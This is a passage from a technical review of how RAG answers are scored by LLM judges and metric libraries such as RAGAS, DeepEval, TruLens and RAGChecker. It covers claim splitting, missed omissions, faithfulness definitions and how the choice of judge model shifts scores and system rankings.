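| Split the answer | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Split the reference | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 |
| Split both | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 |

RAGAS factual correctness in F1 mode most resembles splitting both texts into claims. On false answers, that method beat the rubric by 1 to 4 points, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite, the lightest of the three models. This suggests that claim splitting helps weak judges more than strong ones, though Sonnet 4.6 also gained 3 points from splitting the answer alone. But the rubric had little room for improvement, and a whole misconception is probably easier to notice than one altered date in a paragraph. Stronger judges might therefore still benefit from claim splitting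 on answers like EURECOM's.

### Missing facts

The EURECOM versions rarely remove facts. The model was allowed to omit critical information but was also instructed to keep the original sentence structure where possible, and in the published examples details usually become false or vague instead of disappearing. The experiment therefore reveals little about omissions, which make up half of what F1 measures.

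In Zhang's results, splitting only the answer into claims worked worse than the rubric on incomplete answers for every judge. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers as partial when it split the answer, about 47% with the rubric and 87% when it split the reference. A list of the answer's claims omits any fact the answer leaves out, so the judge can confirm every claim and still miss the gap.

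Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar pattern in medicine. They took reference notes of medical consultations, corrected them against the transcripts and made flawed copies, some with a fact removed and others with a fact added or altered. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the corrected note, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. Across eight judge setups without fact lists, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

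A RAGAS-style recipe, which listed about 62 facts from each consultation and checked the note for each one, reversed the pattern. But listing facts did not solve the problem. The more sensitive of Fox and colleagues' two detectors flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of the complete ones. Clinical notes are longer than most RAG answers, so the exact figures may not carry over.

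The six EURECOM judges were thus tested on altered facts, which judge models seem to handle better than missing ones. If the program had deleted details instead, RAGAS in F1 mode would probably have had a larger lead, because its recall component checks the answer against a list of reference claims. RAGAS in precision mode would have failed completely, because an answer that omits facts but states nothing false keeps a precision of 1.0 until it has no claims left to check.

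Whether an omission should count as an error depends on the purpose of the score. Zhang relabelled 60 of the candidates by hand and accepted nine of the incomplete ASQA answers as correct. One gave the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date on which Congress passed it. Under these looser labels, splitting the answer did better than the rubric for all three judges, and splitting the reference came last. This reversal comes entirely from the nine answers on which the two sets of labels differ. The margins over the rubric were only one or two answers, and one person assigned the labels.

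### When the entailment check is less accurate than the judge

Claim counting depends on entailment checks, which can be less accurate than a direct judge. In the *VersionRAG* comparison, the entailment model was much stricter than the judge, GPT-5.4, and agreed with it on 72% of the answers. The agreement expected by chance was 48%, which gives a kappa of 0.457.

The researchers' blind manual check sampled each combination of verdicts separately:

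| Judge | Entailment model | Answers | Checked by hand | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | 5,283 | 63 | 0 |
| accepts | rejects | 4,521 | 166 | 9 |
| rejects | accepts | 405 | 38 | 22 |
| rejects | rejects | 7,168 | 39 | 1 |

Weighting these checks by group size gives the judge an error rate of 2.5% on accepted answers and 5.5% on rejected ones. Scaling the results in the same table to all 17,377 answers gives error rates of about 4% for the judge and about 27% for the entailment model. Both figures are rough, since the judge's error rate on rejected answers could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, but the difference between the two models is far larger than that uncertainty.

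The entailment model was still useful for one thing, finding answers the judge had wrongly rejected. When it accepted an answer that the judge had rejected, the judge was wrong more often than not. There were only 405 such answers, about 2% of the total, so a person could recheck them all and remove more than half of the judge's wrong rejections. All nine of the judge's wrong acceptances in the sample were for TG-RAG, a competing system that organises documents by date, so they raised its score and not VersionRAG's.

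These results don't contradict EURECOM's, because the VersionRAG metric compared the whole answer with the whole reference, without splitting either into claims, and required each to follow from the other. An answer that adds one true sentence fails this test because the extra sentence doesn't follow from the reference. A correct answer can also fail when the reference is very short. For a question about the oldest Java version in the collection, the reference is "17", and a full sentence about Java doesn't follow from a bare number unless the entailment model is also given the question.

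Whole-answer checks can also accept answers that contain errors. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that correct text around an isolated error can hide it, so it proposes checking claims one by one. In VersionRAG, nearly all of the entailment model's mistakes were rejections of correct answers, and the hand check found no errors among the 63 answers that both models had accepted.

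Splitting the answers into claims would probably have prevented some of those rejections, because an extra true sentence would then have made one claim fail instead of the whole answer. It would have helped less where a correct answer was worded differently from the reference. The EURECOM experiment barely tests this problem, because versions A1 to A4 keep A0's sentences and change only the selected details, which leaves the true claims close to the reference in wording. A real RAG system writes its own sentences, so the entailment check has to recognise correct claims that are worded differently.

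## Four libraries compared on one company's questions

A metric is easy to check against planted errors, but a working RAG system produces its own mixture of mistakes, omissions and refusals. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) scored the answers of an internal RAG system at the French telecoms company Orange and compared the scores with human grades. The metrics came from four libraries: RAGAS, DeepEval (Confident AI), RAGChecker (Amazon) and Opik (Comet).

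RAGChecker's metrics followed the human grades most closely. The study covers a single RAG system and doesn't name the judge models, so this result doesn't show that RAGChecker is the best of the four libraries. Brabant warns that the results depend heavily on the study's design and that the study was not meant to rank the metrics.

### The questions and the human grades

Orange's system answers questions in French from 479 internal documents about the company's products and customer relations. The search step picks five passages, and GPT-3.5 writes an answer from them. To build a test set of 96 questions, employees read the documents a page at a time, wrote questions with correct answers, and marked the text that contained each answer. Fifteen of the questions have no answer in the documents, so the system should reply that it doesn't know.

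Two employees with expertise in language models graded every response under this rubric, paraphrased here:

| Grade | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | Correct, relevant and suitably detailed |
| 4 | Correct, but lacks useful information or includes too much that is unimportant |
| 3 | Partly correct with small errors, or "I don't know" when the reference has the answer |
| 2 | Factually wrong |
| 1 | Off topic |

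The two sets of grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, which Brabant takes as an estimate of the highest correlation an automatic metric could achieve. The real limit is probably higher, because the study compares each metric with the average of the two grades, and averaging cancels some of each rater's error. If those errors are independent and equally large, a perfect metric would reach √(2 × 0.85 / 1.85), or about 0.96.

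### Which metrics followed the grades

Brabant's French original, *Évaluation de métriques de RAG dans un contexte applicatif*, lists 20 metrics that the study compared with the human grades:

| Origin | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Older text metrics | BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BERTScore |
| DeepEval | hallucination, answer relevancy, faithfulness |
| RAGAS | faithfulness, three versions of factual correctness |
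| Opik | hallucination, moderation, answer relevance, usefulness, context precision, context recall |
| RAGChecker | F1, recall, precision |

RAGChecker's three metrics all correlated very strongly with the grades, and recall had the strongest correlation. RAGChecker is claim-based, and LlamaIndex's *RAGChecker* guide defines its recall as the share of the reference answer's claims that the response covers. Unlike recall in RAGAS, this measure doesn't fall when the judge model merges claims in the response.

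METEOR, an old machine translation metric, did surprisingly well. It matches the words of two texts, allowing for word endings and synonyms, and gives recall more weight than precision. That weighting may explain its result, since RAGChecker's recall also did best. Perhaps the system's typical fault was leaving out something the employees expected.

The four faithfulness and hallucination metrics correlated only weakly with the human grades, which Brabant expected because the metrics don't use the reference answer. Refusals probably weakened the correlation further. If the system says it doesn't know when the answer was available, the human grade is 3, but a faithfulness metric may give the reply full marks because it contradicts nothing in the passages. A metric is also unlikely to correlate strongly with the grades if it gives nearly every answer the same high score.

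With only 96 answers, the confidence intervals are wide. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval is 0.58 to 0.79 for a correlation of 0.70, and 0.33 to 0.64 for a correlation of 0.50. Two metrics with overlapping intervals may still differ reliably, because both scored the same answers, which a paired test would account for. Orange's *Evaluation of RAG Metrics in an Application Context* page announces the release of the metric scores, human grades and analysis code, so anyone can run such a test.

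Outsiders can't repeat the scoring because the questions and answers are private, and neither version of the paper names the judge model used with each library. GPT-3.5 generated the answers, but the paper doesn't say whether it also scored them. The libraries' documentation doesn't specify a common judge either. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* page currently gives gpt-5.4 as the default, RAGAS requires the user to supply a model, and the LlamaIndex guide runs RAGChecker on Llama 3 70B. Someone who followed each library's instructions could easily end up comparing judges as well as libraries.

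### Why one RAG system isn't enough

Brabant's own main objection is that the study includes only one RAG system. Any system tends to do better on easy questions, so a metric that measured only how easy a question is, regardless of the answer, would correlate with the human grades. But it would be useless for comparing systems, since every system would get the same score.

Claim recall, one of RAGChecker's retrieval metrics, shows why this worry is realistic. It is the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages contain. Its calculation doesn't use the generated answer, yet its correlation with human grades of the generated answers was close to 0.7. Good passages help a system answer well, but Brabant doubts that this explains the whole correlation, and suspects that claim recall also reflects how easy the question is or how easily a model can extract the answer from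 the passages.

A more direct measure of retrieval, the share of the marked words that the search step found, had a correlation of only 0.35. (That measure is imperfect too. If the search step finds the same fact in a different document, the measure gives it no credit.)

A small invented example shows how the problem arises and what a second system changes. Suppose a metric scores only the ease of four questions, and human raters grade the answers of two systems:

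| Question | Ease score | Grade for system A | Grade for system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

In separate studies of system A and system B, the ease score has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the human grades for each system. But the metric gives both systems an average of 0.6, even though system A is better on every question.

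Adding the second system doesn't help if the researcher computes one correlation across all eight answers, which would still be 0.90. The researcher has to compare the two systems' answers to each question separately. On question 1, the raters prefer A's answer by one grade, but the metric gives both answers the same score. The same happens on the other three questions, so the metric never identifies the better answer.

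Brabant describes several ways to make such a comparison. One is to count how often the metric gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Another is to calculate the correlation between metric scores and human grades across systems for each question, then average the results. With only two systems, these methods measure nearly the same thing, because a correlation between two points can only be 1, −1 or undefined. A third is to correlate each system's average score with its average human grade, which needs more than two systems for the same reason. Two earlier studies that Brabant reviews found that the question-by-question correlation was better at telling good metrics from bad ones.

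Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of the question, but other factors can still produce a misleading correlation. For example, a metric that gives longer answers higher scores would still look good if the better system happened to write longer ones. If both systems use the same search step, their claim recall scores are identical, so the study can't show whether claim recall detects better retrieval. Brabant recommends choosing systems similar to those the metric will later score, though people must grade another full set of answers for each system added.

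According to Brabant, a weak correlation is easier to interpret because a metric that doesn't follow the grades can't be measuring what the rubric describes. That is a reasonable ground for not using faithfulness as a substitute for factual correctness. But the raters never graded faithfulness, so the weak correlation doesn't mean that the faithfulness metrics measure it badly.

### How the libraries define faithfulness

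DeepEval and RAGAS both have a metric called faithfulness, and TruLens has a version called groundedness. All three count a claim against the answer if the retrieved passages contradict it. They differ in how they score claims that the passages neither support nor contradict.

RAGAS's *Faithfulness* page gives the stricter definition. A claim counts only if a reader could infer it from the retrieved passages:

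RAGAS faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

DeepEval, by default, counts a claim as truthful if it doesn't contradict the passages. Its judge model labels each claim "yes", "no" or "idk" (for "I don't know"), and only a "no" lowers the score:

DeepEval faithfulness = (all claims − contradicted claims) / all claims

A setting called penalize_ambiguous_claims makes the "idk" claims count against the answer too, but it is off unless the user turns it on.

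TruLens splits the answer into sentences instead of claims and drops trivial sentences such as "Hi." The judge model grades how well the source supports each remaining sentence, by default from 0 to 3. The library rescales these grades to between 0 and 1 and averages them. A sentence with one supported and one unsupported claim can therefore earn partial credit.

To compare the three, take the passage in RAGAS's own example, which describes Albert Einstein as a German-born physicist and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879. Suppose a system answers, "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879. He played the violin." The second sentence is true, but the passage doesn't mention it. If every judge model reads the passage correctly, the scores are as follows:

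| Library and setting | Violin claim alone | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0 | 0.50 |
| DeepEval, default | 1 | 1.00 |
| DeepEval, ambiguous claims penalised | 0 | 0.50 |
| TruLens, if the judge grades the violin sentence 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the answer had given the date as 20 March instead, the passage would contradict it, and that claim would score zero in all of them.

DeepEval also has a mode that replaces the language model with a separate scoring model called Jev. Jev scores the whole answer on three questions: whether the passages support every claim (weight 2), whether no claim contradicts them (weight 1), and how much of the answer they support (weight 1). For the Einstein answer, the ideal scores would be 0, 1 and 0.5, which give a weighted average of (2 × 0 + 1 + 0.5) / 4, or about 0.38. DeepEval can therefore report a faithfulness score of 1.00 or 0.38 for the same answer.

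The default formula can hide a complete failure of the search step. In *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, the developer eyanpen asked a RAG system a technical question about mobile networks. The system wrote a detailed answer, although the search step had retrieved little more than tables of contents. The judge model labelled all 20 claims "idk", and the answer scored 1.00. With the penalty turned on, the same labels give 0.00.

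eyanpen also found that the judge model labelled a summarising sentence "idk" even though the passages contained the supporting details. With the penalty turned on, a system could lose points for summarising its sources well.

The choice of definition can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the passages support nine of one system's ten claims and contradict the tenth. For a second system, they support five of ten claims and don't mention the rest. RAGAS gives the first system 0.90 and the second 0.50, while DeepEval's default gives them 0.90 and 1.00.

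RAGChecker further divides claims that the retrieved passages don't support. It counts them as "self-knowledge" if the reference answer supports them and as "hallucination" if it doesn't. If the reference answer gave only Einstein's date of birth, the violin claim would count as a hallucination even though it is true.

Refusals are another source of disagreement. TruLens treats a reply such as "I do not know" as grounded, so a system that refused every question could get a perfect groundedness score. A second version of the metric first checks whether the source contains the answer and, if it does, gives refusals low scores. That version is closer to Orange's rubric, which accepts a refusal only when the answer is unavailable.

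A metric's name therefore doesn't identify its definition, and summaries of the definition are sometimes wrong. DeepEval's page defines a truthful claim as one that doesn't contradict the passages, but its FAQ counts a true claim missing from the passages as unfaithful. The score that eyanpen reports fits the first description. Confident AI's platform documentation describes the metric in terms of whether the passages support the claims, as RAGAS does. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* page describes RAGAS faithfulness as the number of contradicting statements divided by the total number of statements. Taken literally, that formula would give a perfectly faithful answer 0, while RAGAS gives it 1.

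### Four frameworks on the same judge model

To see how much the framework itself matters, researchers have to keep the judge model fixed. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this while testing its own evaluator. It ran TruLens, RAGAS, RAGChecker and ARES using the same judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. ARES grades whole answers and can use a small set of human labels to correct its average scores.

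The test reused the 50 answer pairs from the original RAGAS paper. ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair with the Wikipedia text and the other without it. A framework succeeded on a pair if it gave a higher score to the answer that the human annotators found more faithful.

Frameworks often give both answers the same score, so the success rate depends on how the researchers count ties. Li and colleagues report three versions:

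- The best case counts every tie as a success.
- The worst case counts every tie as a failure.
- The middle case counts every tie as half a success.

The middle case is the success rate to expect from someone who tosses a coin whenever the scores are equal. The best case minus the worst case gives the share of ties, and 1 minus the best case gives the share of pairs in which the framework preferred the worse answer. These are the results with Qwen, averaged over five runs, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

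| Framework | Best case | Middle case | Worst case | Ties | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.856 | 14.4% | 0% |
| TruLens | 0.984 | 0.830 | 0.676 | 30.8% | 1.6% |
| RAGAS | 0.960 | 0.922 | 0.884 | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| RAGChecker | 0.976 | 0.936 | 0.896 | 8.0% | 2.4% |

In the best case, TruLens comes second and RAGAS last, and in the worst case they swap places. Each framework's scores are the same in both cases, and only the treatment of ties differs.

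TruLens rarely scored the worse answer higher, but it gave both answers the same score in almost a third of the pairs. Li and colleagues found that it scored faithful answers close to 1 but spread the scores of unfaithful answers over the whole scale, including the top. A tie is less harmful than a wrong choice when someone is choosing between two answers, but any high score for an unfaithful answer is a failure when someone is trying to filter such answers out.

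With 50 pairs, each pair is worth 0.02. The worst-case gap between RAGAS and RAGChecker is less than one pair, so it shouldn't influence the choice between them. The gap between TruLens and RAGChecker is 11 pairs. Both used the same judge model, so the difference must come from the frameworks' prompts, scales and arithmetic.

The size of this effect depends on the judge model, however. With Llama 3.1 70B, the worst-case rates ranged from 0.720 for TruLens to 0.924 for RAGChecker. With GPT-4o, all four frameworks fell between 0.893 and 0.912, a difference of less than one pair. (The three published figures for TruLens with GPT-4o are slightly inconsistent, so one of them is probably a misprint.) The choice of framework may matter less with a stronger judge model, much as claim splitting helped Zhang's lightest judge the most on false answers. The test may also have been too easy to separate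 the frameworks once the judge model was good enough.

Some evidence suggests the test was easy. ROUGE-L, an old metric based on shared sequences of words, gave the more faithful answer a higher score in 90% of pairs, with no ties. That is slightly better than the worst case for all four frameworks with Qwen, though three of them beat it in the middle case. An answer written with a Wikipedia page at hand will share many words with that page, so word overlap is a good clue in this test. It would be a much poorer clue if both answers were based on the same passages and one misreported a date.

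Li and colleagues also tested correctness on 280 questions, each answered by two RAG systems. Human annotators compared the two answers on a five-level scale, and the researchers correlated these preferences with the difference between the scores each framework gave the two answers. Brabant's study lacked this kind of comparison, in which a metric that only detected easy questions would give both answers the same score.

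With Qwen as the judge model, RAGChecker's precision had a Pearson correlation of 0.495 with the human preferences, compared with 0.428 for TruLens and 0.423 for ARES. RAGAS had a correlation of 0.411, but it used an embedding model, which compares texts by overall similarity, instead of Qwen, so its result doesn't belong in this comparison.

RAGChecker's lead at Orange is therefore probably not due only to easy questions. The evidence for this is limited, though, because RAGChecker's developers built this test set. For TruLens and ARES, the researchers also tested only relevance and faithfulness metrics, and reported whichever correlated better. Even so, neither was far ahead of ROUGE-L, which reached 0.395 without a judge model.

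## The same answers scored again by a different judge

Li and colleagues compared frameworks using a fixed judge model. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) instead compared judges, using the same answers and rubric. When Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers, one of two models led the other by 0.10 in accuracy, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.19. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them, the difference was −0.02, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.08. Only the second interval includes zero, so whether one model appears more accurate than the other depends on the judge.

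Other researchers who rescored stored answers with a different judge mostly found that the average scores changed but large differences between systems remained. Small differences often did not, and judges agreed least about individual answers.

### A lead that depended on the judge

Mohammadi's pilot tests what an assistant does when its reference material covers only part of a question. Each question has three parts. For example, someone asks whether they must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. The material might cover the surcharge and the family but not whether healthcare is free after paying. The assistant could then easily answer "Healthcare is free for all of you", which the material doesn't support.

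Mohammadi paired each of five such questions with six packages of material that cover one, two or all three parts, making 30 cases. The models received the material directly, with no search step. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answered every case five times, giving 150 responses each. Both models then repeated the full set with an added sentence telling them to answer only from the material.

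The judge gives a verdict on each part of each response:

| Verdict | Does the material cover the part? | What the response does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answers from the material alone |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answers, but adds an unsupported claim |
| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | Does not answer |
| Correct withholding | No | Makes no claim |
| Unsupported claim | No | Makes a claim anyway |

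A sixth verdict covers refusals on safety or policy grounds, which Mohammadi excludes from the accuracy score. Accuracy is the share of the remaining parts judged "correct answer" or "correct withholding". An added claim counts against a response even if the claim is true, so the score is closer to faithfulness than to factual correctness.

These are the two judges' scores for the same responses:

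| Responses | Accuracy: Haiku judge | Accuracy: Sonnet judge | Added claims: Haiku judge | Added claims: Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, plain prompt | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Haiku 4.5, told to use only the material | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to use only the material | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

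Sonnet gave lower scores in every row, but by different amounts. With the plain prompt, its accuracy scores were 0.24 lower for Haiku and 0.12 lower for Llama, a large enough difference to erase Haiku's lead. When the models were told to use only the material, Haiku stayed ahead under both judges, by 0.12 and 0.09.

The evidence for the reversal is weak. The interval for the lead under the Haiku judge only just excludes zero, and it overlaps the interval under the Sonnet judge. Mohammadi gives an interval for each gap but not for the change between them. The Sonnet judge's result doesn't show that the models are equally good either, since its interval includes both a lead of 0.08 for Haiku and a lead of 0.11 for Llama.

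### Hand labels and a RAGAS check

To find out how far to trust the judges, Mohammadi labelled three random samples of 30 parts without seeing their verdicts:

| Round | Judge | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before the "answer plus claim" verdict existed | Default judge | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2, with the new verdict | Default judge | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3, with clearer rules | Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
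| 3, with clearer rules | Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Sonnet matched two more labels than Haiku in round 3, too small a difference to establish that it is the better judge. Round 3 also used only responses written under the stricter instruction, so it provides no evidence about which judge was right on the plain-prompt responses, where the lead disappeared.

Most disagreements in round 3 concerned answers that slightly overstated the material. For example, the material says that many job sites prohibit bots, and the response answers with a flat "No". Mohammadi reread the ten parts on which the Haiku judge had disagreed. The judge had missed three overstatements, but Mohammadi had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases. The judge's reading was better in two more cases, and the last two were borderline. The human labels are therefore an uncertain standard for the verdict on which the judges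 differ most.

Mohammadi also ran RAGAS faithfulness on 20 of the hand-labelled responses, with Haiku 4.5 as its model. The test was whether a response contained at least one unsupported or added claim, and any RAGAS score below 1 counted as a yes. The pilot's own judge agreed with the hand labels on 19 responses, and RAGAS agreed with them on 15.

RAGAS scored all 20 responses below 1, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean. Its agreement on 15 out of 20 is therefore no better than a rule that flagged every response would achieve, so kappa is 0. No other cut-off would have separated the clean responses from the rest.

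RAGAS checks statements such as "I don't have that information" against the retrieved material, which contains no support for them. Suppose a response makes one supported claim about each of two parts of a question and says it can't answer the third. If RAGAS counts that admission as a claim, faithfulness is 2/3, or 0.67. A response that invented an answer to the third part would also score 0.67. This makes the metric unsuitable when withholding an answer is the right behaviour, though Mohammadi doesn't consider it a flaw in RAGAS.

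These results come from a small pilot in which one person wrote the cases, the rubric and the hand labels. Both judges are Anthropic models, and one judged its own answers.

### A shift of almost a whole grade

A larger re-scoring, with judges that hadn't written any of the answers, found an even clearer difference in how severely the judges graded. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (Chong, 2026) tested four optional features of a RAG system in all 16 combinations. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok 4.3, answered 24 questions about long public documents such as the EU's AI Act. Claude Opus 4.6 compared each answer with a reference and graded its accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5. The quality score averages these three grades, so it covers more than factual correctness.

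GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 then graded the stored answers with the same prompt. Two people graded 24 of them, one per question, without seeing each other's grades or the judge's. Opus 4.6 graded the full set again with a reworded prompt.

| Second scoring | Answers | Average difference from Opus 4.6 | Pearson correlation with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 758 | −0.85 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 758 | −0.53 | 0.84 |
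| Human rater 1 | 24 | −0.43 | 0.69 |
| Human rater 2 | 24 | −0.96 | 0.64 |
| Opus 4.6, reworded prompt | 758 | +0.05 | 0.95 |

Both models and both people were stricter than Opus 4.6. The new wording barely mattered, so the shifts probably come from who did the grading. (Other changes of wording can matter much more, as the next section describes.)

Chong wanted to measure differences between the 16 combinations, which scored from 3.60 to 4.35 under Opus 4.6. The average shift under GPT-6 Sol is larger than that 0.75-point range. If every combination's score fell by the average amount, the best one would score about 3.50 under GPT-6 Sol, below the Opus 4.6 score of the plain system with no extra features. Two teams that used different judges could therefore publish scores that put the best system below the worst.

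The human raters' grades don't show which level of strictness is right, because they differed from each other by 0.53 on average, as much as the two Claude models' grades did. Opus 5.5 was about as strict as rater 1, and GPT-6 Sol was closer to rater 2.

Even so, the main findings about the features survived. Chong reports each effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average scores with and without a feature, divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

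| Feature | What it does | Effect under Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and the reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Looks for gaps in the finished answer and searches again | 0.48 | 0.43 to 0.55, always significant |
| Table-of-contents search | Finds relevant headings and loads whole pages | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.25, always significant |
| Agentic search | Splits the question into smaller searches | 0.14 | Significant only with the reworded prompt |
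| Section expansion | Adds neighbouring passages | −0.01 | No effect |

The completeness check on its own also stayed ahead of every combination that lacked it. Chong explains that each effect is a difference between two averages from the same judge, so a constant shift in the judge's scores cancels out.

If a change of judge doesn't shift all scores equally, it also changes the differences between them. Under Opus 4.6, the benefits of the completeness check and the table-of-contents search seemed to overlap, since using both gained 0.12 less than the sum of their separate gains. Under both other judges, this overlap shrank to 0.07 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Chong had already treated it as tentative because it was the only one of eleven such interactions to stand out, about as many as chance would produce.

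The paper doesn't report whether all 16 combinations kept their order. Several of the best scored within 0.05 of each other under Opus 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.1, so their exact order wasn't reliable even before the judge changed.

### The same winner by a different margin

Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), three researchers at Dell, compared Llama 3.3 70B with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a technical support system in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*. The main judge, GPT-4, graded every reply from 0 to 1 on eight criteria, including whether the retrieved passages supported it and whether it was likely to solve the customer's problem. A weighted average gave the final score. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models being compared, then repeated the scoring under the same rubric.

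| Conversations | Judge | gpt-oss | Llama | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 with short queries | GPT-4 | 0.735 | 0.720 | 0.015 | 0.65 |
| 70 with short queries | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.664 | 0.606 | 0.058 | 0.0005 |
| 63 with long queries | GPT-4 | 0.810 | 0.714 | 0.096 | 0.0011 |
| 63 with long queries | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.714 | 0.659 | 0.055 | 0.0016 |

gpt-oss came out ahead every time, even when its rival was the judge. On long queries, both judges found a clear difference. On short queries, GPT-4 found almost none, while Llama found one that chance would rarely produce. A report on the short queries would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the judge, although the order of the two averages never changed.

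The judges agreed less about individual conversations. Chhabra and colleagues found that Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores, ranged from 0.52 to 0.69 depending on the query type and which model's replies the judges were ranking. Someone looking for the worst conversations to fix would get noticeably different lists from the two judges.

Changing the metric altered the ranking more than changing the judge did. On a RAGAS-style faithfulness metric, Llama scored higher than gpt-oss, 0.84 to 0.58 on short queries and 0.81 to 0.60 on long ones. GPT-4's grades for how well the passages supported the answers are meant to measure much the same property. Llama also scored higher on these grades for short queries, but gpt-oss scored higher for long ones, 0.76 to 0.71.

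### RAGAS against people and other judges

RAGAS scores also depend on the judge model. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compares many configurations of a RAG system using RAGAS faithfulness with GPT-5.1 as the judge, and checks those scores in several ways.

| Comparison with RAGAS on GPT-5.1 | Answers | RAGAS average | Other average | Agreement |
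|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator 1 | 50 | 0.764 | 0.745 | Pearson 0.83, Kendall 0.46 |
| Human annotator 2 | 50 | 0.764 | 0.701 | Pearson 0.77, Kendall 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 0.879 | 0.860 | Kendall 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 220 | 0.727 | 0.697 | Pearson 0.44 |

GPT-5.1 was again the more lenient judge, but only by 0.02 to 0.06. On individual answers, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with RAGAS almost as well as the people did, by Kendall's tau. Opus 4.7 had a much lower Pearson correlation than either person. These figures are only roughly comparable because the samples differed. Opus 4.7 also graded whole answers on a five-step scale instead of counting claims, so that comparison changed the method as well as the judge.

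Two methods can have similar average scores and still disagree on individual answers. In the Opus 4.7 check, the averages differed by only 0.03, but with a pass mark of 0.5 the two methods gave different verdicts on 22% of the answers (kappa = 0.35).

Levy and colleagues conclude that changing the judge shifts absolute faithfulness scores but preserves the ranking of their four main configurations. The evidence for the ranking is weak, because the Sonnet 4.5 check covered only two configurations, and a judge scoring at random would keep two configurations in the same order half the time. They also put the possible shift at 0.08, although the averages in that check differ by only 0.02.

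This matters more when the configurations' scores are close. The four configurations scored 0.765, 0.758, 0.687 and 0.565 when they all used the same prompt to write their answers. A slightly uneven shift could easily swap the top two, but the lowest-scoring one would probably stay last.

Levy and colleagues found signs that RAGAS is unreliable at ranking configurations with similar scores. Two language-model annotators compared answers from 12 configurations in pairs, mostly pairs with similar RAGAS scores, and called 79% of the comparisons ties. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.36 with the RAGAS ranking. With only 12 configurations and so many ties, chance could easily produce a negative correlation, so the result doesn't show that RAGAS had the order backwards. It also doesn't support using RAGAS for fine-grained rankings.

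### Questions on which judges rarely disagree

The choice of judge matters much less when a question has one short, definite answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial RAG products, including one from their own company, CustomGPT.ai, along with a model with no documents. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked the answers to 1,000 short factual questions as correct or incorrect. All three agreed on 98.9% of the answers.

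The published rates imply that about 83% of the graded answers were correct. Three judges who each passed 83% of answers at random would agree unanimously on about 58% of them (0.83³ + 0.17³), so the high share of correct answers doesn't fully explain the agreement. The judges clearly identified the same errors, probably because there is little room to be more or less strict about a name or a date.

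However, even a poor judge can show high agreement on easy cases. In *Little Brains, Big Feats*, Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026) tested 12 judges on Russian questions, mixing genuine examples with mismatched ones that combined questions, answers and passages from unrelated sources. All 12 judges separated the two groups well, with F1 scores from 0.94 to 1.00.

Gemma 3 4B, the weakest judge, still reached an F1 of 0.94. But its faithfulness scores correlated at only 0.37 with the average of all the judges, compared with 0.82 to 0.93 for the other eleven. It also gave the mismatched examples an average score of 0.22 instead of the correct 0. A team that looked only at F1 could have accepted it as a faithfulness judge.

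### Level, ranking and single verdicts

Putting the shifts on a common scale from 0 to 1 makes the studies easier to compare. For Chong's five-point grades, this means dividing the shift by 4.

| Change of judge | Change in average score | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5, plain prompt | −0.24 and −0.12 | A lead of 0.10 disappears |
| Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Sol | −0.21 | The two main feature effects survive |
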